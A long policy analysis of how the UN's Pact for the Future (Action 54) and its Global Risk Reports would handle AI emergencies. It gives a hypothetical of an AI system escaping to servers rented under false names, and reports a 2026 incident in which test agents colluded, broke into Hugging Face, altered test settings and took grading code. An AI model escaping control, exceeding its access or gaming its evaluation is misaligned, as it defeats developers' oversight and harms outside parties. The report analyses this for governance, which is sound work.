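Some writers wanted the UN to connect its reforms with the gravest risks. The United Nations University's *Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, written before the Summit, argues that plans for foresight and emergency response should include long-term catastrophic risks, such as nuclear weapons. Malou Estier wrote about both of the March 2023 briefs for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that now concentrates on frontier AI diplomacy, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Estier's *Response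 to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (2023) argues that protecting future generations means preventing global shocks and existential catastrophes, and calls for a more ambitious Futures Lab. Estier's *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 2* discusses the Emergency Platform.

A week after the launch, the Quaker UN Office made five requests in the Friends World Committee for Consultation's *Summit of the Future Multistakeholder Consultation* (2023). Megan Schmidt, who delivered the statement, wanted the Platform to contribute to peace, protect the rights of people in a crisis, involve young people, act on early warnings and adjust its work as it learned. She did not mention AI, but she asked how the Futures Lab and the planned Global Risk Report would inform early action by the Platform. Guterres had described no procedure for this. Even if the Global Risk Report identified AI as a grave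 danger, nobody running the Platform would have had a duty to prepare for it.

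## What did member states adopt instead, and could it be used in an AI emergency?

Member states adopted Action 54 of the Pact for the Future, a single paragraph that ends by asking the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" for improving the UN's response to complex global shocks. It contains no Emergency Platform, no standing authority to convene one and no automatic trigger. The wording is broad enough to cover an AI emergency, but it gives the Secretary-General no new powers.

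### How the Platform disappeared from the drafts

The ambassadors of Germany and Namibia led the negotiations. Their zero draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dated 26 January, already offered Guterres less than he wanted. Member states would only "encourage" him to write protocols and to convene an Emergency Platform when a shock affected several regions. The draft omitted the word "automatically" and the standing authority he had requested. It also included a promise that any decision to convene the Platform would fully respect the sovereignty, territorial integrity and political independence of states.

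The revision of 14 May, reproduced in Hoffman's study, was stronger in one respect, because member states would "request" Guterres to convene platforms in response to future shocks, which came close to a standing authority. However, the name was now "emergency platforms", plural and in lower case. Hoffman explained that this was meant to show that each crisis would get its own temporary platform, with no permanent body behind it.

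By 17 July, negotiators had dropped the request to convene platforms. Under the United Nations' July draft of the *Pact for the Future* (2024), Guterres would write protocols for convening them, in consultation with member states, and include criteria for starting and ending them. The criteria for ending platforms would have filled a gap in his own brief, which had none. The negotiators also added "national ownership and consent" to the guiding principles and specified that platforms must not interfere with the Security Council's role in maintaining peace.

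The co-facilitators sent a third revision on 27 August under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. At least one delegation objected, according to IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024). A fourth revision followed on 13 September under the same procedure, and a covering letter from the United Nations (2024) gave delegations until 5 p.m. on 16 September to object.

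In the relevant action of the United Nations' September draft of the *Pact for the Future* (2024), negotiators replaced emergency platforms with a request to "consider approaches to strengthen" the UN system's response. They must have made this change in the eight weeks after 17 July, but the drafts do not record which delegations asked for it. The text put to the General Assembly has the same operative words as the September draft, apart from punctuation.

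| Draft | Name used | What the Secretary-General would do | Main reassurance to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 26 January 2024 | An Emergency Platform | Write protocols and convene the Platform when a shock strikes | Respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity |
| First revision, 14 May | Emergency platforms | Convene platforms in future shocks and write protocols | Temporary platforms only |
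| Second revision, 17 July | Emergency platforms | Write protocols, with criteria for starting and ending platforms | National consent; no interference with the Security Council |
| Fourth revision, 13 September | None | Consider approaches | Existing authorities only |
| Action 54, adopted 22 September | None | Consider approaches | Existing authorities only |

Some smaller edits would also matter in an AI emergency. From July onwards, the definition required a shock to harm "a significant proportion of countries" as well as of the world's people. A disaster confined to China and India, where more than a third of humanity lives, could have qualified under Guterres's 2023 definition but probably would not under the adopted one, because it would affect only two of the UN's 193 members.

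In July the negotiators still described the response a shock requires as "multistakeholder", which in UN usage means that companies, experts and civil society take part alongside governments. By September they had removed that word and added "whole-of-government". This moved the emphasis towards governments, although in an AI emergency a company's engineers might be the only people who understood the system involved. The Secretary-General can still "engage with relevant stakeholders", so he could invite an AI developer to a meeting.

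The negotiators also weakened the Secretary-General's own role, changing "coordinate the whole multilateral system" in July to "promote the coordination" of it by September. They added a sentence stating that an "armed conflict does not by itself constitute a complex global shock", though it could in some cases affect several sectors.

### Who objected, and how supporters replied

Hoffman identified China and members of the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries, as the strongest critics, though he thought none of them rejected the idea entirely. The most vocal supporters were in Western and Northern Europe.

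Sovereignty was one of the main concerns. Under the original proposal, the Secretary-General could have declared a global emergency and invited outside organisations to respond, even if an affected government disagreed. Some developing countries insisted that he must follow the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. Supporters had always said that taking part would be voluntary, and they added national consent to the draft to address this concern.

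Critics also argued that the Platform would duplicate existing work, because UN agencies already coordinate relief and the Platform would only add a layer of politics above them. Supporters replied that it would not be a new layer, and Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen described it as a mechanism agreed between governments, not an institution. Hoffman replied more persuasively that several agencies may each have authority over part of a crisis while nobody has effective authority over the whole.

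The Security Council was a harder problem, even though the July draft promised not to interfere with it. Hoffman noted that a single veto can stop the Council from acting, which is a reason to have another way of bringing governments together. By the September draft, the platforms were gone, leaving the Council little to object to, and the corresponding paragraph no longer mentioned it.

The critics who thought the Secretary-General could already do everything proposed added that, if he could not, governments would have to amend the Charter. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the members and all five permanent members of the Security Council. Action 54 settles the matter in the critics' favour with the phrase "within existing authorities", which limits the Secretary-General to what he can already do.

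The proposal failed despite the concessions. On 5 September Hoffman wrote that the new wording had calmed many concerns and that governments would agree to "some type of coordination mechanism", but eight days later the co-facilitators circulated a text without one.

Even the weaker version had opponents. The journalist Colum Lynch (2024) reported in *UNGA 79 special edition*, a newsletter from the development news outlet Devex, that Pakistan objected to five provisions of the draft, including the one on global shocks. Pakistan was writing on behalf of the Like-Minded Group, whose members include China, Russia, Iran, Egypt and Cuba. Lynch did not give the group's reasons. Global Policy UN Watch's *Special Edition* (2024) reports instead that the group formally objected to three paragraphs of the fifth revision, about differing responsibilities for sustainable development, government debt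 and climate finance. It is not clear which account is right, but the objections did not change the request to the Secretary-General.

Russia made a broader complaint about sovereignty on the day of the vote. Backed by Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, it proposed an amendment to stop the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". According to the official record of the meeting (United Nations, 2024), the Russian delegate threatened to leave the consensus on the Pact and the Global Digital Compact if the amendment failed. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no decision on the amendment, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact by consensus. Global Policy UN Watch reports that Russia and Argentina later distanced themselves from the Pact's commitments.

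Governments at the Summit disagreed about AI in other parts of the text. According to Lynch, Russia opposed provisions including a call for restraints on the use of AI in conflict. Diplomats dealt with military AI under peace and security and with civilian AI in the Global Digital Compact, which covers only "the non-military domain". None of the known objections to emergency platforms was about AI, so governments do not seem to have dropped the platforms to avoid regulating it.

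### What became of the standard operating procedures

In the first Global Risk Report, the United Nations committed the Secretary-General to finalising standard operating procedures by December 2025, although Action 54 did not require him to produce anything. The procedures would strengthen both the "anticipation of" complex global shocks and the response to them, whereas Action 54 refers only to a response. They could therefore set out what staff should do about a danger that had not yet caused any harm.

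No finished procedures appear to be public, and there is no public sign that the UN has used or rehearsed any, so outsiders cannot tell whether they mention AI. They may exist as an internal document, since instructions to UN staff do not need governments' approval and the UN does not publish all such instructions.

The best public evidence is an undated progress page, the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, which lists two steps as completed. The UN was to set up an internal task team by the end of April 2025, and by the end of June staff were to prepare a short paper mapping existing mechanisms, defining the main concepts and explaining how to involve member states. Neither step produced operating procedures. The Secretary-General's Executive Office was then to consult governments in the last quarter of 2025, which left at most three months to hear from them and finish the procedures by the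 December deadline.

Keeping such procedures secret would make them less useful in an AI emergency, because a government or developer that had never seen them would not know whom to call, what information to give or what the UN might ask of it. The UN could keep names and telephone numbers confidential and still publish the rest.

The UN's division of work on the Pact may also have kept AI specialists away from this task. The Stimson Center's *Flagship Initiative #2* describes six working groups and two task teams under the Secretary-General. The International Telecommunication Union and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lead the group on digital technologies, whose remit includes the Global Digital Compact. The Executive Office leads the work on complex global shocks. Its staff could ask the digital group for help, but Action 54 gives them no particular reason to.

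IISD reports that the General Assembly is due to review the Pact in 2028, which will give governments a chance to revise the arrangement. That is a long wait given how quickly AI is changing.

### A cyberattack that stops payments and hospitals

Suppose criminals use AI to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Card payments fail in forty countries, and hospitals lose access to patient records and have to turn ambulances away. This is clearly an event, and it harms both finance and health. It would probably meet the UN's definition, although governments could argue about whether forty countries are a "significant proportion" of 193, because the UN has set no number.

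The attack would also fit categories that UN staff already use. Large-scale disruption in cyberspace was one of the seven shocks in the 2023 brief, and "breakdown in cybersecurity" is one of the 28 risks in the first Global Risk Report. The United Nations defines a breakdown in cybersecurity as widespread failure to protect digital systems from unauthorised access, attack and misuse. This definition applies whether or not the attackers used AI.

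In the most hopeful of the report's four scenarios for the future, a sudden cybersecurity breakdown threatens to leave billions of people in "digital darkness", but governments and companies fix it within hours. The scenario is set in a world with much stronger international cooperation, and it leaves out who called whom and which body organised the response. It is meant to illustrate the benefits of cooperation and would be of little use as an emergency plan.

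Software companies and national cybersecurity agencies would do most of the urgent work. The Secretary-General could help by pressing governments to share information about the flaws and by drawing attention to countries that could not restore their hospitals alone. He might also need to involve an AI company, which could cut off the attackers' access if they were using a model that ran on its servers. Nobody could withdraw a model that the attackers had downloaded and were running themselves.

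A dispute about who was responsible could slow the response. If several governments blamed another state, they might call the attack an act of war and take it to the Security Council. Action 54's sentence on armed conflict would not prevent the Secretary-General from addressing the effects on payments and hospitals, but it would give the accused state an argument against his involvement.

### An outbreak from a pathogen designed with AI

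Suppose that a small group uses an AI system to help design a virus and releases it in an airport. People fall ill in several cities, and doctors do not know where the virus came from. The UN would have even less difficulty categorizing this emergency. The first Global Risk Report defines biorisks as outbreaks of "natural, accidental, or deliberate origin", so officials could act without first finding out how the virus was made. If it spread around the world and overwhelmed health systems, it would also count as a new pandemic. The report also lists lethal biological weapons under a third category, weapons of mass destruction.

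The early outbreak would not yet be a complex global shock, because it would affect too few people and perhaps only the health sector. This gap would matter less because the World Health Organization (WHO) has its own procedures for raising the alarm about a disease and could begin work long before the outbreak had closed schools or stopped trade. Under Action 54, the Secretary-General must support specialised agencies and not duplicate their work, so he would leave the medical response to the WHO and concentrate on money, trade and political support.

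However, doctors and epidemiologists would not necessarily know what to do about the AI system. Someone would have to find out which model the group had used, whether other people had asked it for similar help, and whether its developer could block such requests. If the group had made one virus, it might be designing another. Action 54 does not assign this work to anyone, and an outbreak can easily take up all the attention of the people handling it.

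### A system that has escaped but done no visible damage

The UN would find it hardest to respond to an AI emergency in which no one has yet been hurt. Suppose an advanced AI system copies itself from its developer's computers to servers rented under false names in several countries. The developer discovers this a day later but cannot shut down all the copies. Hospitals and banks are working normally, and nobody knows what the system will do next.

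This is not a complex global shock under the UN's definition, because it has had no "severely disruptive and adverse consequences" for countries or their people and has not affected several sectors. The definition has no criterion for probability, and member states asked the Secretary-General only to strengthen the UN's response, though it could be argued that an event with probable consequences should count too. The four factors in the 2023 brief would have led to much the same result.

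If the copies later began to attack payment systems, the incident would become the cyberattack described above, and the Secretary-General could treat it as a shock. By then there might be many more copies, in more countries, and they would be harder to stop.

Other dangers can also exist before they cause harm. A dangerous virus may be missing from a laboratory before anyone is ill, and a reactor may be failing before it releases any radiation. Neither would be a complex global shock at that stage. But governments do not depend on Action 54 for early warning of these dangers, because they have separate alarm procedures for disease and nuclear accidents. They have no equivalent procedures for AI.

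The Global Digital Compact, adopted on the same day as Action 54, includes some wording better suited to an AI emergency. Member states recognised in it that new technologies bring "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". They also said that their cooperation must be able to anticipate and monitor emerging technologies, with effective human oversight of AI throughout its life cycle. A Secretary-General could quote these principles to governments in an emergency, but they don't specify whom to contact or what to do.

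Under Article 99 of the Charter, which some of the Platform's critics cited, the Secretary-General can still bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion "may threaten" international peace and security. He does not have to wait for harm, so this old power suits an escaped AI system better than Action 54 does. He could also invite governments to an informal meeting on his own initiative. But any permanent member could veto a Council decision, including one that was home to the company responsible.

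The more basic difficulty is that the Secretary-General might never hear about an AI emergency. The developer would be the first to know and might want to keep quiet while it tried to fix the problem. Its government might do the same for security reasons. Action 54 does not oblige either of them to inform the UN. To be useful here, the promised procedures for anticipating shocks will need to include an arrangement with developers or governments to pass on warnings before there is any damage.

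### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave a small indication of how the world responds to such a case. AI agents built by OpenAI, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were being tested on their hacking ability. During the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

METR, which independently tests AI systems, investigated in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also said, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research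 computers, changed settings in the test and retrieved private grading code.

The break-in was not a complex global shock by any reading of the definition. Hugging Face was the known outside victim, and large numbers of people did not suffer severe consequences. The incident also does not match the escaped system described above, because there is no evidence that the agents permanently escaped OpenAI's control. But it had some of the same features. A large group of agents got past limits their developer thought were in place, attacked an outside company and worked together in a way nobody had approved.

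The known responses came from a company, an independent evaluator and a US state. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR examined what the agents had done and why. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit may persuade developers to be more careful, but this one came about four months after the attack, too late to help contain it.

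There is no public sign that anyone alerted the UN at the time or that a UN body took part in the response. This was reasonable because only one company was known to have suffered a break-in, and the UN would probably have had little to contribute. Leaving the UN out would have been much more serious if the agents had spread to computers in many countries and OpenAI had been unable to stop them. In that case, the Secretary-General could have called a meeting once he learned of it, but OpenAI would not have had to attend.

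## How does the UN Global Risk Report define and measure AI risk?

The first Global Risk Report includes "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies" among its 28 risks. This category would probably cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control, but the UN's definition does not mention loss of control, and its examples are more familiar harms such as bias and misinformation. The UN scored each risk by combining how likely and how severe respondents thought it was, which gives little weight to unlikely disasters, however bad they would be.

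### How the UN chose the 28 risks

The United Nations started with more than 40 well-known risk reports by public bodies, companies and civil society groups. It found over 100 risks in these reports and sorted them into five categories: societal, technological, economic, environmental and political.

Researchers at the University of Denver then defined each risk, reviewed the research on it, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and considered its wider effects. A risk made the shortlist if its probability was "non-negligible" and it would significantly harm both humanity and ecosystems. The report does not include the probability estimates, so readers cannot compare them with the survey respondents' opinions.

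The UN thanks its five regional commissions and nine of its departments and agencies, including the World Health Organization and the Office for Disarmament Affairs, for help with the list and the definitions. It does not name the International Telecommunication Union or UNESCO, although both had worked on AI for years. The acknowledgements may be incomplete, but they suggest that experts on disease and weapons had more influence over the wording than experts on AI.

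### Who answered the survey

The UN ran the survey online from February to May 2024. It sent links to people it had identified as having professional experience in risk and asked them not to share the links. It told them the questionnaire would take about 25 minutes.

The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. Of the 675 it removed, 144 came from people who had not consented, and 511 from people who had completed less than 53 per cent of the survey after the section on personal details. The other 20 were six duplicates from member states and 14 responses that the UN could not clearly assign to a group.

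| Group | Respondents | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Risk experts and academics | 436 | 39.2% |
| Civil society organisations | 387 | 34.8% |
| Private companies | 106 | 9.5% |
| UN staff | 86 | 7.7% |
| Officials of member states | 83 | 7.5% |
| Others | 13 | 1.2% |

Governments of 83 of the 193 member states took part, and each could give only one valid response. The UN sought civil society respondents from organisations it had accredited and business respondents from members of the UN Global Compact, its corporate responsibility scheme. Respondents with these ties to the UN may view international institutions more favourably than other people do.

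Of the respondents, 46.3 per cent came from Europe and Northern America and 19.7 per cent from Sub-Saharan Africa. Only 8.1 per cent came from Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, which includes China, and 7.1 per cent from Central and Southern Asia, which includes India. The UN does not mention weighting the responses to correct for this imbalance. Since respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia ranked AI higher than those in Europe and Northern America, a sample more representative of the world's population might have ranked it higher overall.

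In the question about respondents' fields of expertise, the closest option to AI was "information, communications and technology". The report does not give the number of people who chose it. The UN told respondents that they did not need specialist knowledge of any particular risk, and they could always answer "don't know". This is reasonable for a survey of opinion, but many respondents who rated AI may not have followed it closely.

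### What the definition of AI risk covers

The United Nations defines the negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies as "adverse effects, whether intentional or unintentional", on societies and ecosystems. These effects result from progress in AI and "related technological capabilities", such as generative AI. The definition lists increasing inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation as examples, and allows for others.

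The definition of AI risk does not specify how bad the effects must be. By contrast, a "new pandemic" in the same list has to overwhelm health systems and cause high mortality, and the definition of weapons of mass destruction uses the atomic bomb as its standard. Respondents were supposed to think of harm to a large portion of humanity, but both biased software used in many countries and human extinction could meet that test, so two people could give AI the same rating while thinking of very different dangers.

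The category also groups AI with other technologies but doesn't list them. In one scenario, the UN gives quantum computing and advanced energy as other examples of frontier technologies. People may feel very differently about these than about AI, and a joint rating would hide that. The World Economic Forum's 2026 report lists AI and frontier technologies as separate risks. Its respondents ranked AI fifth over the next ten years and frontier technologies 25th, according to *Global Risks in 2026* by the trade publication MHL News.

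The UN's examples overlap with other risks on its list. Inequality and misinformation each have their own entry, and "large-scale war" and "geopolitical tensions" cover conflict. The examples therefore draw attention to how AI worsens familiar problems, and none is a danger that would exist only because of AI, such as a system that resists being shut down.

| Danger from AI | Closest entry in the UN's list | Does the definition name the danger? |
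|---|---|---|
| Misinformation made with AI | AI and frontier technologies; misinformation and disinformation | Yes |
| A pathogen designed with AI | Biorisks; weapons of mass destruction | It names deliberate outbreaks and biological weapons, but not AI |
| A large cyberattack using AI | Breakdown in cybersecurity | It names attacks, but not AI |
| A company that gains too much power through AI | Technology-driven power concentration | Yes, though without mentioning AI |
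| A government that uses AI to escape all checks on its power | Technology-driven power concentration | No, though the general wording could include it |
| Loss of human control over an AI system | AI and frontier technologies | No, though "unintentional" effects would include it |

The entry on power concentration is the most useful addition. The UN defines it as the growing centralisation of influence, control and authority that technological advances make possible, and adds that power can accumulate "in the hands of private companies". The definition does not mention governments, which could use AI to watch their citizens or replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. It also seems to be written for power held by people, so it would not easily cover an AI system that gained control of important resources.

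Cybersecurity is relevant because an escaped AI system might break into computers to copy itself, but the cybersecurity entry covers only the break-in. Respondents could be very worried about hacking without believing that an AI system would ever pursue its own aims.

Dividing the dangers of AI among several entries is defensible, because a hospital attacked with AI needs much the same help as one attacked without it. But readers can't add the entries together to find out how worried respondents were about AI. Someone who feared an AI-designed virus might have rated biorisks high and AI moderate.

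Some respondents may have relied on the names of the risks alone, because the United Nations displayed the definitions only when a person hovered over a name or tapped it on a phone. Respondents could suggest up to three missing risks at the end of the survey, but the report does not list their suggestions, so readers cannot tell whether anyone proposed loss of control.

### How the importance score works

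Respondents rated every risk twice on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated how likely it was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". They also rated how severe the impact would be if the risk occurred by then, from no impact to extremely severe.

The UN calls the resulting importance score a "compound measure" and does not publish the formula, but it almost certainly multiplied the two ratings. The published scores run from 23.4 to 37.2, while adding the ratings could give at most 14 and averaging them at most 7. Multiplying them could give up to 49, and the published scores would then correspond to typical ratings of about 4.8 to 6.1, which are plausible on this scale.

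If respondents considered a disaster fairly unlikely but as severe as possible, and rated it 3 for likelihood and 7 for severity, it would score 21, lower than all 28 published scores. A nearly certain problem with modest effects, rated 7 for likelihood and 3 for severity, would also score 21. A disaster with the maximum severity rating would need a likelihood rating above 3.3 to outscore the lowest-scoring risk and 5.3 to equal the highest.

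Multiplying likelihood by severity is a standard way to estimate risk. It works well with real probabilities and losses, but a seven-point scale compresses enormous differences into a few steps. For example, a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people causes 80 million deaths on average, 80 times as many as a disaster that is certain to kill one million. A respondent might reasonably rate the first disaster 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity, and the second 7 and 4. The UN's scores would then be 7 for the first and 28 for the second.

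The score is also hard to interpret for a category as broad as AI. A respondent who is sure that AI will spread misinformation might rate likelihood 7, then think of human extinction when rating severity and choose 7 again. This gives the maximum score of 49, although the respondent does not believe that extinction is likely. Another respondent with the same opinions might think only of misinformation and rate severity 3, which gives a score of 21. The survey could therefore overstate or understate concern about an AI catastrophe, and the published figures do not show which.

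The UN surveys perceptions of risk because they influence policy. That is a good reason to ask for opinions but a weaker reason to rank dangers by them, since an unfamiliar danger may receive little attention only because few people have heard of it. According to allAfrica, the UN cautioned in the report's second edition that some environmental risks had fallen in the rankings because they were less visible, not because they were less dangerous, and that issues with less attention often lose funding.

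The UN could have published respondents' likelihood and severity ratings separately, which would have shown whether they thought AI risks were likely, severe or both. It also asked respondents to rank the five risks that most needed action by international institutions, and they could rank an unlikely catastrophe first. The UN planned to give five points for each first place and one for each fifth place, but the report does not include the results.

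### How the UN measured preparedness

For preparedness, the United Nations gave each respondent only five randomly chosen risks and asked how well international institutions could identify each one in advance, make it less likely, and limit the damage if it happened. The preparedness score is the average of these three ratings, again from 1 to 7. With 1,111 respondents and 28 risks, fewer than 200 people on average rated each risk, including AI.

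The question about limiting damage included "timely and full recovery", which is possible after a financial crisis or an earthquake but not after extinction. Damage control counts for a third of the score, even though only the ability to foresee and prevent a catastrophe helps when the damage would be permanent.

The United Nations calls a risk a "Global Vulnerability" if it has high importance and low preparedness. Eleven risks qualified, including AI, technology-driven power concentration and breakdown in cybersecurity. The UN marked them with a shaded area on a chart but gave no numerical limits. A note describes vulnerabilities as "a product of the scores" on importance and preparedness. "Product" presumably means "result", because multiplying the scores would give better-prepared risks a higher total.

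### Four futures without an AI failure

The UN Futures Lab drew on the survey to write its four scenarios. The United Nations' web version, *UN Global Risk Report scenarios*, presents them in almost the same words as the report.

| Scenario | International cooperation | Central event | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Collapsing | Ice shelves collapse and seas rise | Countries and companies use it to monitor the environment and gain an advantage |
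| Status Quo | Unchanged and uncoordinated | A fake video campaign shows a country preparing for war against an ally | Not mentioned by name |
| Progress | Improved | A new pandemic breaks out | It improves as countries cooperate against the disease |
| Breakthrough | Strong | A cybersecurity breakdown cuts off billions of people | A field for further cooperation, with AI "safely integrated" around the world |

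In these stories, nobody loses control of an AI system, and AI does not cause the main disaster, except perhaps through the fake videos in Status Quo. The videos are convincing, and their makers quickly translate them into local languages, which AI would make much easier. Governments respond with an arms race in digital technology and build more data centres, but the harms in the story are pollution, electronic waste and shortages of raw materials.

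Breakdown comes closer to describing the danger of concentrated power. A few countries and companies with satellites and AI can protect their own people from a changing climate, and they use this to gain economic, political and security advantages. But the technology is only one of their advantages in a world that rising seas have already badly damaged.

In the two hopeful scenarios, good AI governance follows from success on another problem. Cooperation against a pandemic prepares the way for international rules on frontier technologies, and the quick repair of a cybersecurity failure leads to safe AI. Governments might learn to trust one another this way, but the UN Futures Lab does not describe what the rules would require, who would test the systems, or what would happen if a developer ignored a warning.

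The scenarios include no AI disaster, partly because of how the United Nations chose their central events. It based the scenarios on the ten risks that respondents had connected most strongly with other risks, and AI was not among them. Each scenario also had to feature a Global Vulnerability. Of the three technological vulnerabilities, the Lab chose a breakdown in cybersecurity, the only one in the top ten. The Lab did not apply the top-ten criterion strictly, though, since natural hazards and a new pandemic each got a scenario despite ranking lower.

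The Lab could also have included AI at a later stage, when it looked for "triggers", unusual events that could greatly alter the situation and for which institutions might be least prepared. An AI system that escaped human control would have been an obvious candidate. The Lab then used a University of Denver computer model covering 188 countries to work out the possible consequences, but the published versions leave out most of the results.

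The scenarios are less useful for testing institutions because both the level of cooperation and the disaster change from one to the next. A united world repairs a cyber failure in hours and a divided one suffers terribly from rising seas, but readers don't learn how a divided world would handle the cyber failure. Putting the same AI emergency into all four worlds would have shown much better how far cooperation could help.

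### What the 2023 study of escalating hazards did differently

The 2023 study *Hazards with Escalation Potential* examined which hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council produced it with researchers from the Simon Institute, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and University College London.

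They also set a much higher threshold than the Global Risk Report. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that would kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population or change humanity's future course, while still allowing recovery. They admitted that the 10 per cent figure was arbitrary and noted that some researchers preferred 25 per cent. By their estimate, COVID-19 had killed between 6 and 20 million people, or around 0.1 per cent of the population, so a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger.

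The study drew on a review of research on catastrophic risk, two online consultations with experts and a survey. In the survey, specialists judged which of the 302 hazards in an existing catalogue could escalate. The analysis used 254 responses and excluded hazards with fewer than five responses. All 26 people who gave an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could escalate. On flash floods, 38 thought so and 39 did not.

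The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption and attacks on internet-connected devices;
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

AI could not appear in this list because it was not among the 302 hazards. Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing, and the study added both as processes that could create or worsen many of the hazards. It described AI as able to make wars, pandemics and cyberattacks more dangerous, and as "an existential risk in and of itself".

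They described the danger that the UN's later definition leaves out. They warned that future systems might improve themselves, try to preserve themselves and pursue aims people could not understand. They also discussed misalignment, in which a system fails to follow its makers' imperfectly expressed goals, and the danger of giving advanced systems control over infrastructure or weapons. They added that AI could have worldwide effects before it surpassed people at everything.

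The study is good evidence that experts had described these dangers to the UN, but weak evidence of how many experts took them seriously. It does not report how many respondents mentioned AI, and most of what it says about AI comes from earlier research. A few specialists could decide whether a hazard made the list, and the inclusion of harmful algal blooms suggests that some of them set a low bar for what could become a global catastrophe. The Simon Institute, which works on long-term risks, paid for the literature review and the survey.

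The authors also asked only whether a hazard could escalate, not how likely it was to, so a government could not use their list to decide how to divide its money between volcanoes and AI. But they had a good reason for putting severity first. They argued that risk assessments concentrate on the most likely and frequent events, which leaves governments unready for the worst ones. The Global Risk Report's importance score has the same weakness.

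The UN had easy access to this study when it prepared the Global Risk Report. Its disaster-reduction office gave the report "core support", and the UN also thanks the Simon Institute for taking part in consultations and reviews. The study came out about five months before the UN settled its list of 28 risks in February 2024. The report does not explain why the UN left loss of control out of the examples in its AI definition, though adding it would have taken a few words.

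### What changed in the 2026 edition

The second edition used a somewhat larger survey than the first, which covered 136 countries. Xinhua reports that respondents assessed 28 risks in the same five groups, again rated likelihood, severity, timing and preparedness, and said what helped or hindered a good response.

AI and frontier technologies still share one entry, separate from technology-driven power concentration and cybersecurity breakdown. Neither the United Nations' summary of the new edition nor the news coverage mentions a revised definition of AI risk or new scenarios.

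The questions seem to have changed in at least two places. In 2024, respondents could say that a risk was "currently occurring" or would arrive in one to seven years. The 2026 results include the share of people who expected large-scale war "within one year", so the UN has probably changed the answer options. allAfrica also reports that 86 per cent of respondents thought funding for risk reduction was insufficient. In 2024, inadequate funding was one of 13 listed barriers, and respondents could choose two for each risk, so the new figure probably comes from a separate question.

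Keeping the same 28 risks lets the UN track changes in opinion, which was one of its aims for the second edition, but it also leaves AI in a category from early 2024. AI systems became far more capable between the two surveys, so respondents in 2026 may have understood "AI and frontier technologies" quite differently from respondents two years earlier. A higher score could mean that respondents thought the old dangers had grown, or that they had begun to think about new ones.

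## How does AI rank against pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons in the two UN surveys?

In the 2024 survey, AI ranked 17th of the 28 risks in importance, almost level with weapons of mass destruction, slightly behind pandemics and far behind climate change. By 2026 respondents were much more worried about AI and much less worried about disease, though climate change was still first.

### The 2024 scores

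The United Nations published these figures in the first edition. Importance combines likelihood and severity, and preparedness is the average of the last three columns, rated from 1 to 7.

| Risk | Importance | Rank | Preparedness | Identifying the risk | Reducing its likelihood | Limiting the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change inaction | 37.2 | 1st | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Biorisks | 32.3 | 11th | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
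| New pandemic | 32.1 | 12th | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 16th | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 17th | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 31.5 | | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Nuclear weapons come under the entry for weapons of mass destruction, which also includes chemical, biological and radioactive weapons. The climate entry is unusual because it describes a failure to act, which 70 per cent of respondents thought was already harming a large part of humanity. Its likelihood rating was therefore bound to be high, whereas respondents had to guess whether a new pandemic or a nuclear attack would happen.

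AI's score is far from climate change's but close to those of the other three risks. The UN does not publish margins of error. If individual importance scores had a standard deviation of 12, which is plausible on a scale that goes up to 49, chance alone could easily move the average of 1,111 people by 0.7 points in either direction. The survey therefore cannot show whether respondents considered AI or weapons of mass destruction more important, and AI scored only about one point lower than pandemics. Small changes in score can also move a risk several places in the middle of the list. The risks ranked 11th to 20th were all within two points of one another, and 1.7 more points would have lifted AI from 17th place to tenth.

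AI's preparedness score was below average almost entirely because respondents rated international institutions half a point worse at identifying AI risks than at identifying the average risk. They rated institutions about average at reducing AI risks and limiting the damage.

Respondents also thought institutions would be better at limiting the damage from AI than the damage from weapons of mass destruction. Many were probably thinking of familiar harms such as biased software or misinformation, which people can correct afterwards, because this would be a strange opinion about an AI system that had escaped human control.

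Guterres wrote in the preface that "we remain dangerously unprepared" for the risks that matter most, but the respondents judged preparedness less harshly. They gave AI a score of 4.1, just above the midpoint of the scale, and scored only three of the 28 risks below 4.

### When respondents expected the harm

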